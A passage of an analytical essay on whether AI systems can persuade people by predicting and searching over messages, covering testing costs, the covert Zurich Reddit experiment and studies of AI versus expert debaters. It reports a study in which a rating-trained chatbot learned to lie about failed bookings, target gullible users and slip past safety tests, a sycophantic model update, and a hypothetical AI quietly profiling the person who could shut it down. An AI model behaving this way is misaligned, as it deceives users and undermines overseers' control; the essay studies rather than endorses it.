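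Dalmiere and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned nothing new in the preference stage, because that stage's pairs came from the same data as the stage before. The signal may also have been weak. Each rating in Anthropic's data came from one reader, so an argument could win its pair because its reader was easier to persuade that day. The researchers used only pairs with a large gap, but this doesn't remove the problem, since luck also produces large gaps.

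## Noisy feedback and the cost of testing on real people

A charity can learn almost nothing about a letter's effect from one donor's reply. It has to compare many people who received the letter with many who didn't. Sceptics say this makes persuasion slow and expensive to learn. We can quantify their objection and use the same figures to calculate how much money a response model saves.

### How many people a comparison takes

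Suppose people rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. A researcher wants to know which of two messages works better. By convention, the test should have 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) and a 5% significance level (a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none). The number of people who must read each message is then about

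n = 15.7 × (spread of answers)² / (difference in effect)²

where 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². A 1-point difference takes about 9,800 people per message, and a 3-point difference takes about 1,090.

A test needs fewer people if they also answer the same question before they read the message. If the earlier answers correlate at 0.8 with the later ones, they account for 64% of the variance in the later answers. Removing that variance cuts the number of people needed from 9,800 to about 3,500. But people who have just given an answer may want to stick to it.

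In their study of campaign adverts, Hewitt and colleagues use practitioners' figure of $2.50 per person for a survey test. At that price, testing for a 1-point difference between two messages costs about $49,000, or about $18,000 with the earlier question.

These figures overstate the charity's problem. It will send one of the two letters anyway, so it doesn't need proof, and any evidence that helps it pick the better letter more than half the time is useful. If the letters differ by 1 point, the charity will pick the better one 61% of the time after trying each on 100 people, and 81% of the time after trying each on 1,000.

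### A response model priced in test subjects

A test gives each message a score, as a response model does, so we can calculate how accurate the test's scores are. Suppose the true effects of the messages have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average answer of n people contains noise with a variance of 625/n, since 25² is 625. The correlation between test scores and true effects is therefore

r = √( n / (n + 625) )

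Testing each message on 100 people gives an r of 0.37. Solving the formula for n gives the number of test subjects per message that a response model of known accuracy can replace:

n = 625 × r² / (1 − r²)

| Accuracy (r) | People per message | People per message, with an earlier question | Cost per message at $2.50 each | Cost for 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26 | 9 | $65 | $6,500 |
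| 0.4 | 119 | 43 | $298 | $29,800 |
| 0.6 | 352 | 127 | $879 | $87,900 |
| 0.8 | 1,111 | 400 | $2,778 | $277,800 |

The headline tests suggested an r of up to about 0.4 for a strong language model given no results from the audience, and about 0.6 for a model trained on thousands of past tests. If those figures hold for beliefs, the trained model is about as accurate as a test with 350 subjects per letter. Ranking 10,000 letters that accurately by testing them would cost the charity $8.8 million.

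A charity with a fixed budget of, say, $25,000 can test letters on 10,000 people. By the selection formula, it does best to test 15 to 20 letters on 500 to 700 people each, and the winner will be about 1.25 points better than an average letter. Spreading the same people over 100 letters gains only 0.9 points. If the charity instead uses a response model with an r of 0.6 to rank 100 letters, it gains 1.5 points without recruiting anyone.

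The charity can also combine the model with a test. If their errors are independent, using the model is equivalent to adding test subjects. For example, a model as informative as a test on 352 people, combined with a test on another 352, is equivalent to testing 704 people and gives an r of 0.73.

This conversion applies only to messages similar to those used to measure r. A response model may be less accurate on an unusual letter, whereas a test on real people works as well on that letter as on an ordinary one. The model also needs training data from real people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 conversations, which would have cost about $141,000 at $2.50 each. The actual cost was probably higher, because a nine-minute conversation costs more than a short survey. However, a developer pays this once and can use the model on any number of messages.

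### What campaigns gain by testing their adverts

The table assumes that true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point. If messages differ less than that, a test needs many more people, because n grows with the square of the ratio of the spread of answers to the spread of true effects. Hewitt and colleagues measured the spread of true effects in the tests that campaigns ran through the company Swayable. The two right-hand columns below are estimates that assume answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

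| Contests | Average effect of an advert (points) | Spread of true effects (points) | People per advert | Accuracy of the test (r) | People per advert for r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.42 | 479 | 0.78 | 550 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.47 | 348 | 0.33 | 5,000 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.34 | 717 | 0.34 | 9,600 |

In 2018, a test on a few hundred people ranked adverts well. In 2020, tests of a similar size had an r of only about a third, because the adverts hardly differed.

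This is a reason to be cautious about lists of winning adverts. According to Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, the company tested messages for the overwhelming majority of battleground congressional campaigns in 2025, and the top 10% of adverts can persuade on any topic. If Swayable picked that top 10% by raw test results with an r of 0.33, only about 11% of their measured lead over the average advert would be real, and the rest would come from the winner's curse.

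Even so, the tests are a good investment for a large campaign. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a US Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to make an advert and wins one vote for every $200 of airtime. Given how much adverts varied in their data, a campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing. With $1 million, it would gain about 1,600 votes on top of the 5,000 that untested adverts would win. With $5 million, it would gain about 15,200 on top of 25,000. A rich campaign gains more because it can run the winning advert more often. If adverts hardly varied, a campaign should spend nothing on testing.

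The $15,000 for making each advert would pay for 6,000 test subjects, so production takes up much of the budget. Language models nearly eliminate the production cost of written messages. Argyle and colleagues recommend them to researchers as a cheap way to produce many variations of an argument in the same tone and style. A charity that can write letters for almost nothing should test more of them.

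Campaigns can't save money by learning general rules from old tests. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants label the adverts for features such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts, then looked for those that predicted persuasive effect. Almost every pattern changed between elections. Only "pushiness" consistently predicted larger effects, and only on how much people in the two 2020 groups liked a candidate, not on how they would vote. A response model trained on one election might therefore be much less accurate in the next. Results seem to last longer within one election, since Hewitt and colleagues found that policy adverts that did better in one test also tended to do better six months later.

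The larger worry is that surveys may not measure what campaigns care about. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives an average effect of 1.51 points in surveys for the 2020 races below the presidency, but an estimated effect of 0.015 points in the field, about 100 times smaller. The simulations assume that the differences between adverts shrink by the same factor. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of this assumption, though they cite studies in which the messages that did best in surveys or laboratories also tended to do best on real behaviour. Testing it with votes would be close to impossible, because detecting an effect of 0.015 points would take about 174 million people in each group, more than have ever voted in a US election.

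Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* and concluded that campaign contact almost always fails to persuade a meaningful number of voters in general elections.

### When the outcome is money

Businesses can count sales but still struggle to tell which adverts work. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, studied 25 large field experiments with US retailers and financial firms, which spent $2.8 million on the adverts between them. A typical campaign cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25% return, it had to raise purchases by 35 cents per person, when the average person spent $7, with a standard deviation of $75. Even a campaign that profitable would explain only about 0.0005% of the variation in what people buy.

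With 200,000 people, the firm would fail 74% of the time to detect that the campaign had any effect. With two million, it would usually succeed. By the formula above, comparing two versions of the campaign whose effects differed by half of the 35 cents would take about 2.9 million people per version. Telling a return of 15% from one of −5% takes hundreds of millions of person-weeks (one person observed for one week). The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median confidence interval on a campaign's return was over 100 percentage points wide.

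Sales records without an experiment don't help, because advertisers choose whom to reach. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advert that needs to win over one person in 6,000 to break even. If the people who saw it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who didn't, that difference would be 600 times the effect of the advert. The charity's records of handwritten letters had the same flaw.

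Sceptics can argue that an AI system would face the same noise, but proponents can use this evidence too. If advertisers have always had poor feedback, they can't have come close to finding the best messages. Lewis and Rao note that similar firms in the same industry spend very different amounts on advertising, which suggests that competition doesn't correct mistakes quickly. A system that can predict responses without waiting for sales might therefore beat human advertisers easily. Researchers can't tell from the data how much better the best messages would be, because the same noise affects their measurements.

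### Sending more people to the better letters

A charity can use its test subjects more efficiently by changing the test as results arrive. In an *adaptive trial*, the researcher first divides people evenly among the messages, then assigns more people to the messages that are doing well. Suppose the charity has 10,000 test subjects and 40 letters. It tries every letter on 125 people, then tries the best five on another 1,000 people each. The letter with the best combined results from both stages will be about 1.5 points better than the average letter, compared with 1.25 points for the best design with equal groups.

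Advertisers and websites often continuously adjust the share of visitors shown each version, so that each new visitor is more likely to see whichever one currently looks best. This works well for clicks, which arrive within seconds, but a charity whose donors take weeks to reply would finish its mailing before it had any results to act on. People's reasons for giving may also change during a long trial. If an earthquake brings in unusually generous donors in the second week, the letters sent most often that week will look better than they are.

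Adaptive trials use participants more efficiently, but they still require testing on real people. Here they gain 0.25 points over an ordinary trial, much less than the gain from having a good response model.

### Substitutes for a test audience

Several companies now sell simulated audiences. A customer uploads draft adverts, language models answer as members of the target market, and the customer gets a ranking without recruiting anyone. Asking for 10,000 simulated respondents is as easy as asking for 100, which makes the service look far more precise than a real survey.

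Extra simulated respondents add almost nothing, because they all share the errors of the underlying model. Asking more of them only averages out the random variation between answers. If the model has an r of 0.4, its ranking is about as good as one from testing each message on 119 real people, however many respondents it simulates. With an r of 0.1, the equivalent is about six people.

A seller can show that its simulated panel matches the answers of a real survey, but Li and Ji found with climate messages that this is weak evidence of r. Measuring r directly is expensive. With 100 messages, the 95% interval around a low correlation extends about 0.2 on either side. If the customer also wants a good estimate of each message's effect, using 1,100 people per message, the check costs about $278,000. The check is worth paying for only if the customer will later rank many similar messages or the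 seller can spread the cost over its customers.

Another substitute for testing on real people is to let AI systems practise on one another, as the AI prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' study did with simulated jurors. This is nearly free, but it teaches a system what works on a language model rather than on people.

The cheapest source of real responses is a chatbot that people already use. Suppose 2 conversations in 1,000 end with the user writing that the chatbot changed their mind, and a new version raises this to 2.2. Detecting the improvement takes about 820,000 conversations per version. A university probably couldn't pay for that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might have them within a day. Noise and cost would matter very little to that company, but it would still need to know whether those messages reflect real changes of mind.

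### Clicks, ratings and "you convinced me"

Suppose the company wants lasting changes of belief but can only record clicks, and that the two correlate at 0.4 across messages. However many clicks it collects, the correlation between its scores and lasting belief change can't exceed 0.4. Ten million clicks per message would then be no better than asking 119 people what they believe. Lewis, Rao and Reiley warn in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* that firms can make badly wrong spending decisions when they judge online adverts by such intermediate measures.

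Clicks mostly measure curiosity. A user who writes "you convinced me" may only be polite, and nobody asks the same user again a month later. The effects of some messages may also fade faster than others. Hewitt and colleagues note that a campaign might do better with an advert that has a weaker initial effect but a longer-lasting one, and that researchers know little about how much messages differ in how long their effects last.

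Ratings have a worse problem, because a user can give a thumbs-up for being told that they were right all along. A system trained on ratings may learn to agree with people, which is almost the opposite of changing their minds. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what such training does. They took a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings:

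- Users who described a harmful temptation gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported them, and it learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed, the chatbot learned to say that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the bad consequences.
- On politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user thought, however extreme.

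These habits appeared after only a few rounds of training. In another experiment, just 2% of the users in the first setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on it, and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not detect the problem. Adding safety training along the way barely changed the behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

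All the users were language models that Williams and colleagues told what kind of feedback to give, and Williams and colleagues call the setting with unsure users unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't measure how many real people reward harmful advice. It does show that a system can learn whom to manipulate from ratings alone, without being given a response model or asked to persuade.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. The system had learned to please its users, which is a different skill from persuading them of a belief that someone else has chosen. But a chatbot that agrees with everything people say may make them more certain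 of it, so training on ratings can still change beliefs.

### The Zurich trial on Reddit

Researchers can avoid artificial surveys by testing messages on people who don't know they are in an experiment. A team from the University of Zurich did this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unsigned draft, the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and covered 1,061 posts, of which 478 remained after deletions.

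404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that AI-run accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some of the accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence shelter or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes three versions of the AI. One wrote generic arguments, another had learned the forum's style, and the third tailored its arguments to traits such as age, gender and politics, which a language model had inferred from the poster's history.

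The accounts received 137 deltas. The draft claims success rates three to six times the human rate of about 3%, with 18% for the personalised version. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The same model, GPT-4o, reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had people rate similar arguments it had written. Linch thinks the lies make the trial more realistic, because anyone using AI persuasion for harm would lie too.

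The claimed rates are less solid than they look:

- More than half of the posts disappeared. If people whose minds hadn't changed were more likely to delete their posts, the rest overstate the AI's success. In the extreme case where no deleted post would have earned a delta, 18% becomes 8%.
- The accounts earned about 8 deltas per 100 comments, less than the lowest rate claimed for any version, so the team must have counted something else, perhaps posts. If the human rate is per comment but an AI account could reply several times under one post, the comparison favours the AI.
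- People who comment on the forum choose which posts to answer, so the human rate doesn't come from a randomised control group.
- A delta records what the poster said that day, and the team had no way to find out whether the poster still agreed a month later.

The trial was also small for comparing kinds of message. If the 478 posts divided evenly, each version had about 160, and the 95% interval around 18% runs from 12% to 24%. Distinguishing a rate of 18% from one of 17% would take about 22,700 posts per version. At the rate the trial collected usable posts, testing just two versions would take more than 30 years. A covert tester on a single forum could learn that AI comments work, but could not improve them much by trial and error.

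On 26 April 2025, the forum's moderators told its users about the experiment. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) quotes the team's defence that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that a person had checked every comment for harm. The team apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. At first, the university issued the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, because it judged that the project gave important insights and that the risks were minimal.

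Reddit then banned the accounts and announced that it would send formal legal demands. The university told 404 Media that the team had decided not to publish (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Its ethics committee had earlier given the team non-binding advice to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The committee now plans stricter reviews. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a commentary in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, calls the research flawed and the ethical breach the bigger issue.

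Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, told her followers that the experiment had also harmed the forum, since its users could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. A tester who gets caught makes the next test harder, because the audience becomes suspicious. But rules and reputations mainly restrain testers who have something to lose. The Zurich accounts operated for months before the moderators told users about them, and a tester with no ethics committee and no university's reputation to protect would never have to explain itself. Platforms and chatbot companies can test even more easily, because they can vary what their own users see without creating false accounts.

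### A target who can be tried only once

Testing is worth the money when the sender will use the result many times. A $25,000 test costs 2.5 cents per recipient if the charity then writes to a million people. If the charity wants one wealthy person to leave it an estate, it has only one response to learn from, which gives a letter's score an r of about 0.04. Sending a second letter doesn't help much, because the first has already changed how the person reads it.

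An AI system that wants to win over the head of a company or the person responsible for shutting it down faces the same problem. The cost might not stop it, because $25,000 is a small sum for a target like that. It could pay for tests on people who resemble the target, but these tests only measure what the target has in common with them. Suppose that half of the variance in a letter's effect on the target comes from quality that everyone responds to, and half from how well the letter fits the target in particular. Then even a perfect test on other people would correlate with the effect on the target at only r = 0.71. If the standard deviation of fit is twice that of quality, as in the more generous case considered for personalisation, the limit falls to 0.45.

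Going beyond that limit takes knowledge of the individual, and the digital twins reached correlations of only about 0.2 across people. A chatbot that the target uses every day could learn more without raising suspicion by talking with them often about other things. Each conversation would reveal what they worry about and which kinds of argument they accept. It is unclear how well reactions to small requests would predict the reaction to a very large one, and the system could test the large request only once.

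## Do more capable models persuade better, and why?

If better world models make better manipulators, more capable AI systems should persuade better, and they should do it by predicting people better. In experiments, recent models out-persuade skilled humans in conversation. But most of their advantage seems to come from how much they can say, and there is little sign of that advantage outside experiments.

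### Larger models and single messages

Larger language models, meaning those with more parameters, do better at most tasks. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested whether they also write more persuasive messages. They had 24 models write 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten US policy issues. Some of the 25,982 American participants read one of these messages, some read one by a human researcher, and a control group read none. The average change in agreement roughly followed

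effect in points = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters / 37.9 billion)

so every doubling in size adds about 0.9 points. Going from 10 to 20 billion parameters gains as much as going from 300 to 600 billion. Direct comparisons were even less favourable to size. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, leading commercial models of early 2024, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly beat the human researchers.

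The formula alone doesn't imply that progress will stop, since a tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 points, half as much as an average message achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues based their prediction of a ceiling on their analysis of why size helped. They scored the messages for length, readability, vocabulary, and moral and emotional language, and none of these reliably predicted which models were more persuasive. The only reliable predictor was whether a model wrote coherent text that stayed on topic and argued for its assigned side. Once they allowed for this, size made no significant difference. The best models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it can't rule out that later models will persuade in ways that none of the 24 did.

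This is evidence against the idea that large models write better messages because they understand readers better. It is weaker evidence about search, since none of the models searched. Even after the researchers adjusted for the issue and the model, the messages' effects had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. By the selection formula, picking the best of 100 such messages with an accuracy of only 0.3 would add about 2.6 points, nearly as much as a tenfold increase in model size. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the spread comes from garbled or off-topic messages that a good model wouldn't write.

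The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, limits the claim to people who read one message once. Conversations may be different. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that in the 2025 British experiments, a conversation moved people 41% to 52% further than a single message. Argyle and colleagues, however, found no clear benefit from talking to GPT-4. Size still helped in the British conversations, but the training that developers do after a model's initial training helped more. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, expects future gains from both, but perhaps more from the later training.

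### Contests with skilled humans

Earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders mostly found that neither was clearly more persuasive. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found no significant difference on average.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports a much harder test for the AI. Clark described this study in his June 2026 newsletter under an earlier title. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with human persuaders or with one of six AI models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

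In three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The table gives the results for four groups of humans, pooled across these studies.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
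|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead, and a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament had started with 1,154 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which positions to argue, and everyone else had to argue the same ones. The four most persuasive people in each of the three skilled groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

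The highest of 318 estimates of individual humans' persuasiveness was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Of the participants who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. These results weaken the sceptics' claim that persuasion has a low ceiling that skilled people already reach, at least for short text conversations between strangers.

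It's harder to tell how much of this comes from newer models. The AI's effect was larger than the average effect in the 2025 British experiments, but the conversations were longer and the debaters had picked positions they expected to be easy to argue. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best, which suggests that newer models have some advantage. But a comparison of six models from four companies can't separate general ability from differences in how each company trains its models.

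### What coaching and slower typing revealed

In the first study, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. To find out whether humans could learn to compete, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have said at any point.

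When the debaters returned, they wrote longer messages with 54% more checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. They trailed the AI in the same study by 4.1 points, down from 6.0.

The researchers also made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write about as much. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

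Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI persuades better than people because it supplies more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Slowing the AI down lowered its ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much listeners had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered its rating for how well listeners felt understood by only about half as much. The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, listening or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts.

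Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a chatbot that Cornell professor David Rand's team built to change Americans' preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump before the 2024 election. An average conversation lasted about six minutes and had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advert. Rand similarly credits the models' ability to come up with large amounts of information and explain it clearly.

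The information doesn't have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether listeners thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how often the partner was wrong (r = 0.05).

The slowed-down AI differed from the full-speed version in speed, length and number of claims, so the experiment can't prove that the number of claims caused the difference in persuasion. But the number of claims did predict persuasion better than length did.

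### Does choosing the right facts count as prediction?

These results make it unlikely that the AI understood its listeners much better than the debaters did. If it had, it should still have won at the same length and speed. It only tied, even though it still made more claims, about 12 per conversation against roughly 4.6 for the coached debaters, judging by the published increase. When the analysis included the slowed-down AI, humans did about 1.4 points better than an AI that made the same number of claims, a difference just short of statistical significance. The debaters may have been slightly better at choosing facts or reading the listener.

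Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument the listener is most open to. In the last case, the AI is searching for a persuasive argument by trying many on the listener, without a model of how the listener will respond. Suppose a charity has 50 facts about its work and only one would persuade a particular donor. Twelve facts chosen at random have a 24% chance of including it, and 37 have a 74% chance. A charity that could predict the donor's response would need to state only one. A persuader can therefore use more facts instead of better predictions when the listener is willing to read a lot.

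Proponents can reply that choosing apt facts is itself prediction. A model might know thousands of facts about housing and pick a few dozen that make a good case and answer what the listener has just said. To do this, it must somehow represent which facts people find convincing, and that representation is by definition a response model. This is a fair point, and the 2025 British experiments give it some support. When a response model chose among candidate replies, the extra claims accounted for only a small part of the gain in persuasion.

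But that kind of prediction is mostly about people in general. In the same experiments, information about the particular listener added less than half a point, and in Moore and colleagues' game, o3 won about half of its games against people while asking hardly any questions. An experiment could separate predicting people in general from predicting a particular listener by giving every listener the same number of facts, chosen either at random, for a typical person, or for that listener. The difference in persuasion between the last two groups would measure how much predicting the particular listener adds.

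AI might also have an advantage unrelated to its messages. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments on questions like whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people believe that an AI has no real opinion to change, so they see little point in arguing with it. This effect could explain the contests with debaters only if participants guessed that they were talking to an AI, and some may well have guessed when long replies arrived instantly.

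The AI's long, fast messages may also have left listeners less time to think of objections. If that happened, the AI's effects should have faded faster than the humans', because psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade faster. But the AI's effects did not fade faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

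### Asking for money

In the fourth study, the researchers tested whether the AI could also get people to act. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, while a control group had an unrelated conversation. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The AI got more people to give, and donors gave more.

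Earlier work had found that filling a conversation with information has less effect on political action than on opinions. The researchers therefore told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which had worked in a previous experiment. So the strategy came from past tests on people rather than from the AI's predictions about them.

Participants were also giving away at most £1 that they had just received, whereas AppcoUK's campaigns had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Linch thinks the paper overstates its result for this reason. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

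### Little sign of it in the world

Linch rates current AI's persuasion as between that of the median human and the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales. The rating covers persuasion in a broad sense, including getting attention, building relationships, spreading new ideologies and deceiving people, so an AI could beat champion debaters in a 14-minute chat and still deserve it. Linch expects that experiments understate what current models can do, but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world.

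Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, is more definite. He looked for AI persuasion in politics and on social media, and found none that worked:

- Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, lost badly, and did worse than the polls had predicted.
- Some campaigns used chatbots to canvass by text message. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied.
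- In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The adverts are weak evidence about conversation, since in the 2024 experiment AI wrote single messages no better than people did. The election results are even weaker evidence. Suppose a campaign's chatbot texted every voter, 1.7% replied, and the conversation moved each person who replied by 12.9 points, the immediate effect in the 2026 experiments. The average voter would have moved by about 0.2 points, or 0.03 if only 1.9 points of the effect lasted until election day. Polls in key races missed the Democrats' support by about four points, so comparing polls with results couldn't have revealed a shift that small. The midterms do suggest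 that AI persuasion didn't decide the election, but we would expect that even if the AI was as persuasive as the one in the experiments.

Good covert persuasion is hard to detect on social media too, so people may not have noticed the kind of case Tadepalli asks for, in which a no-name account changes a person's mind with an AI-written slogan. The Zurich accounts on Reddit collected 137 deltas before the forum's moderators told its users about them, and OpenAI can't report operations it hasn't found. Proponents should be careful with this reply, though, because it could excuse any failure to find evidence.

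Another explanation is that few people have seriously tried, which would not be evidence for or against the four premises. Even if chatbots worked well, campaigns might not have adopted them yet, because feedback on votes is so noisy that they would struggle to learn this. The savings may not be dramatic either. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

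Tadepalli thinks persuasion is easy in experiments because participants have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and trust the AI by default. If beliefs outside experiments are much firmer, that matters for prediction plus search, because premise 3 fails when no message has much effect. The 2026 experiments only partly address this concern. The AI won over nearly half of the opponents it talked to, but the disagreements were over ten policies that debaters had chosen, and the opponents were willing to discuss them for pay.

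### Getting people to listen

Simon thinks it is easier to be persuasive than to get someone's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the number of people who see a message online varies far more than how persuasive it is, so reach may matter more.

The argument from prediction and search also applies to attention, because attention is a response. A charity can search for the opening line most likely to get a reply, as it can for the letter most likely to get a gift. Replies and clicks arrive quickly and in large numbers, and a model trained on past headline tests predicted clicks fairly well. If the argument is right, search should succeed at getting attention sooner than at changing firm beliefs. A 1.7% reply rate would count against the argument if the campaign had optimised its opening messages and still got no more replies than a human's text would. Tadepalli doesn't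 report whether the campaign optimised them or how many replies a human's text would get.

A chatbot doesn't have to win people's attention when they start the conversation themselves. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, some of them to ask about politics. These users resemble Tadepalli's easy participants, since they have chosen to read long answers and probably trust them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further and describes a hypothetical AI that also influences a person's allies and nearly everything they see online. Tadepalli excludes systems that control what people see from his survey because he wanted to test the kind of direct persuasion that experiments measure.

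Campaigns have noticed that voters ask chatbots for advice. Marketplace describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots had no information about his race. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website, to give the chatbots a source. Campaigns can influence chatbots' answers only through the websites that chatbots learn from, but the companies that build the chatbots can change the answers directly. These companies also don't have to persuade anyone to start a conversation, and the midterm results don't measure how much influence this gives them.
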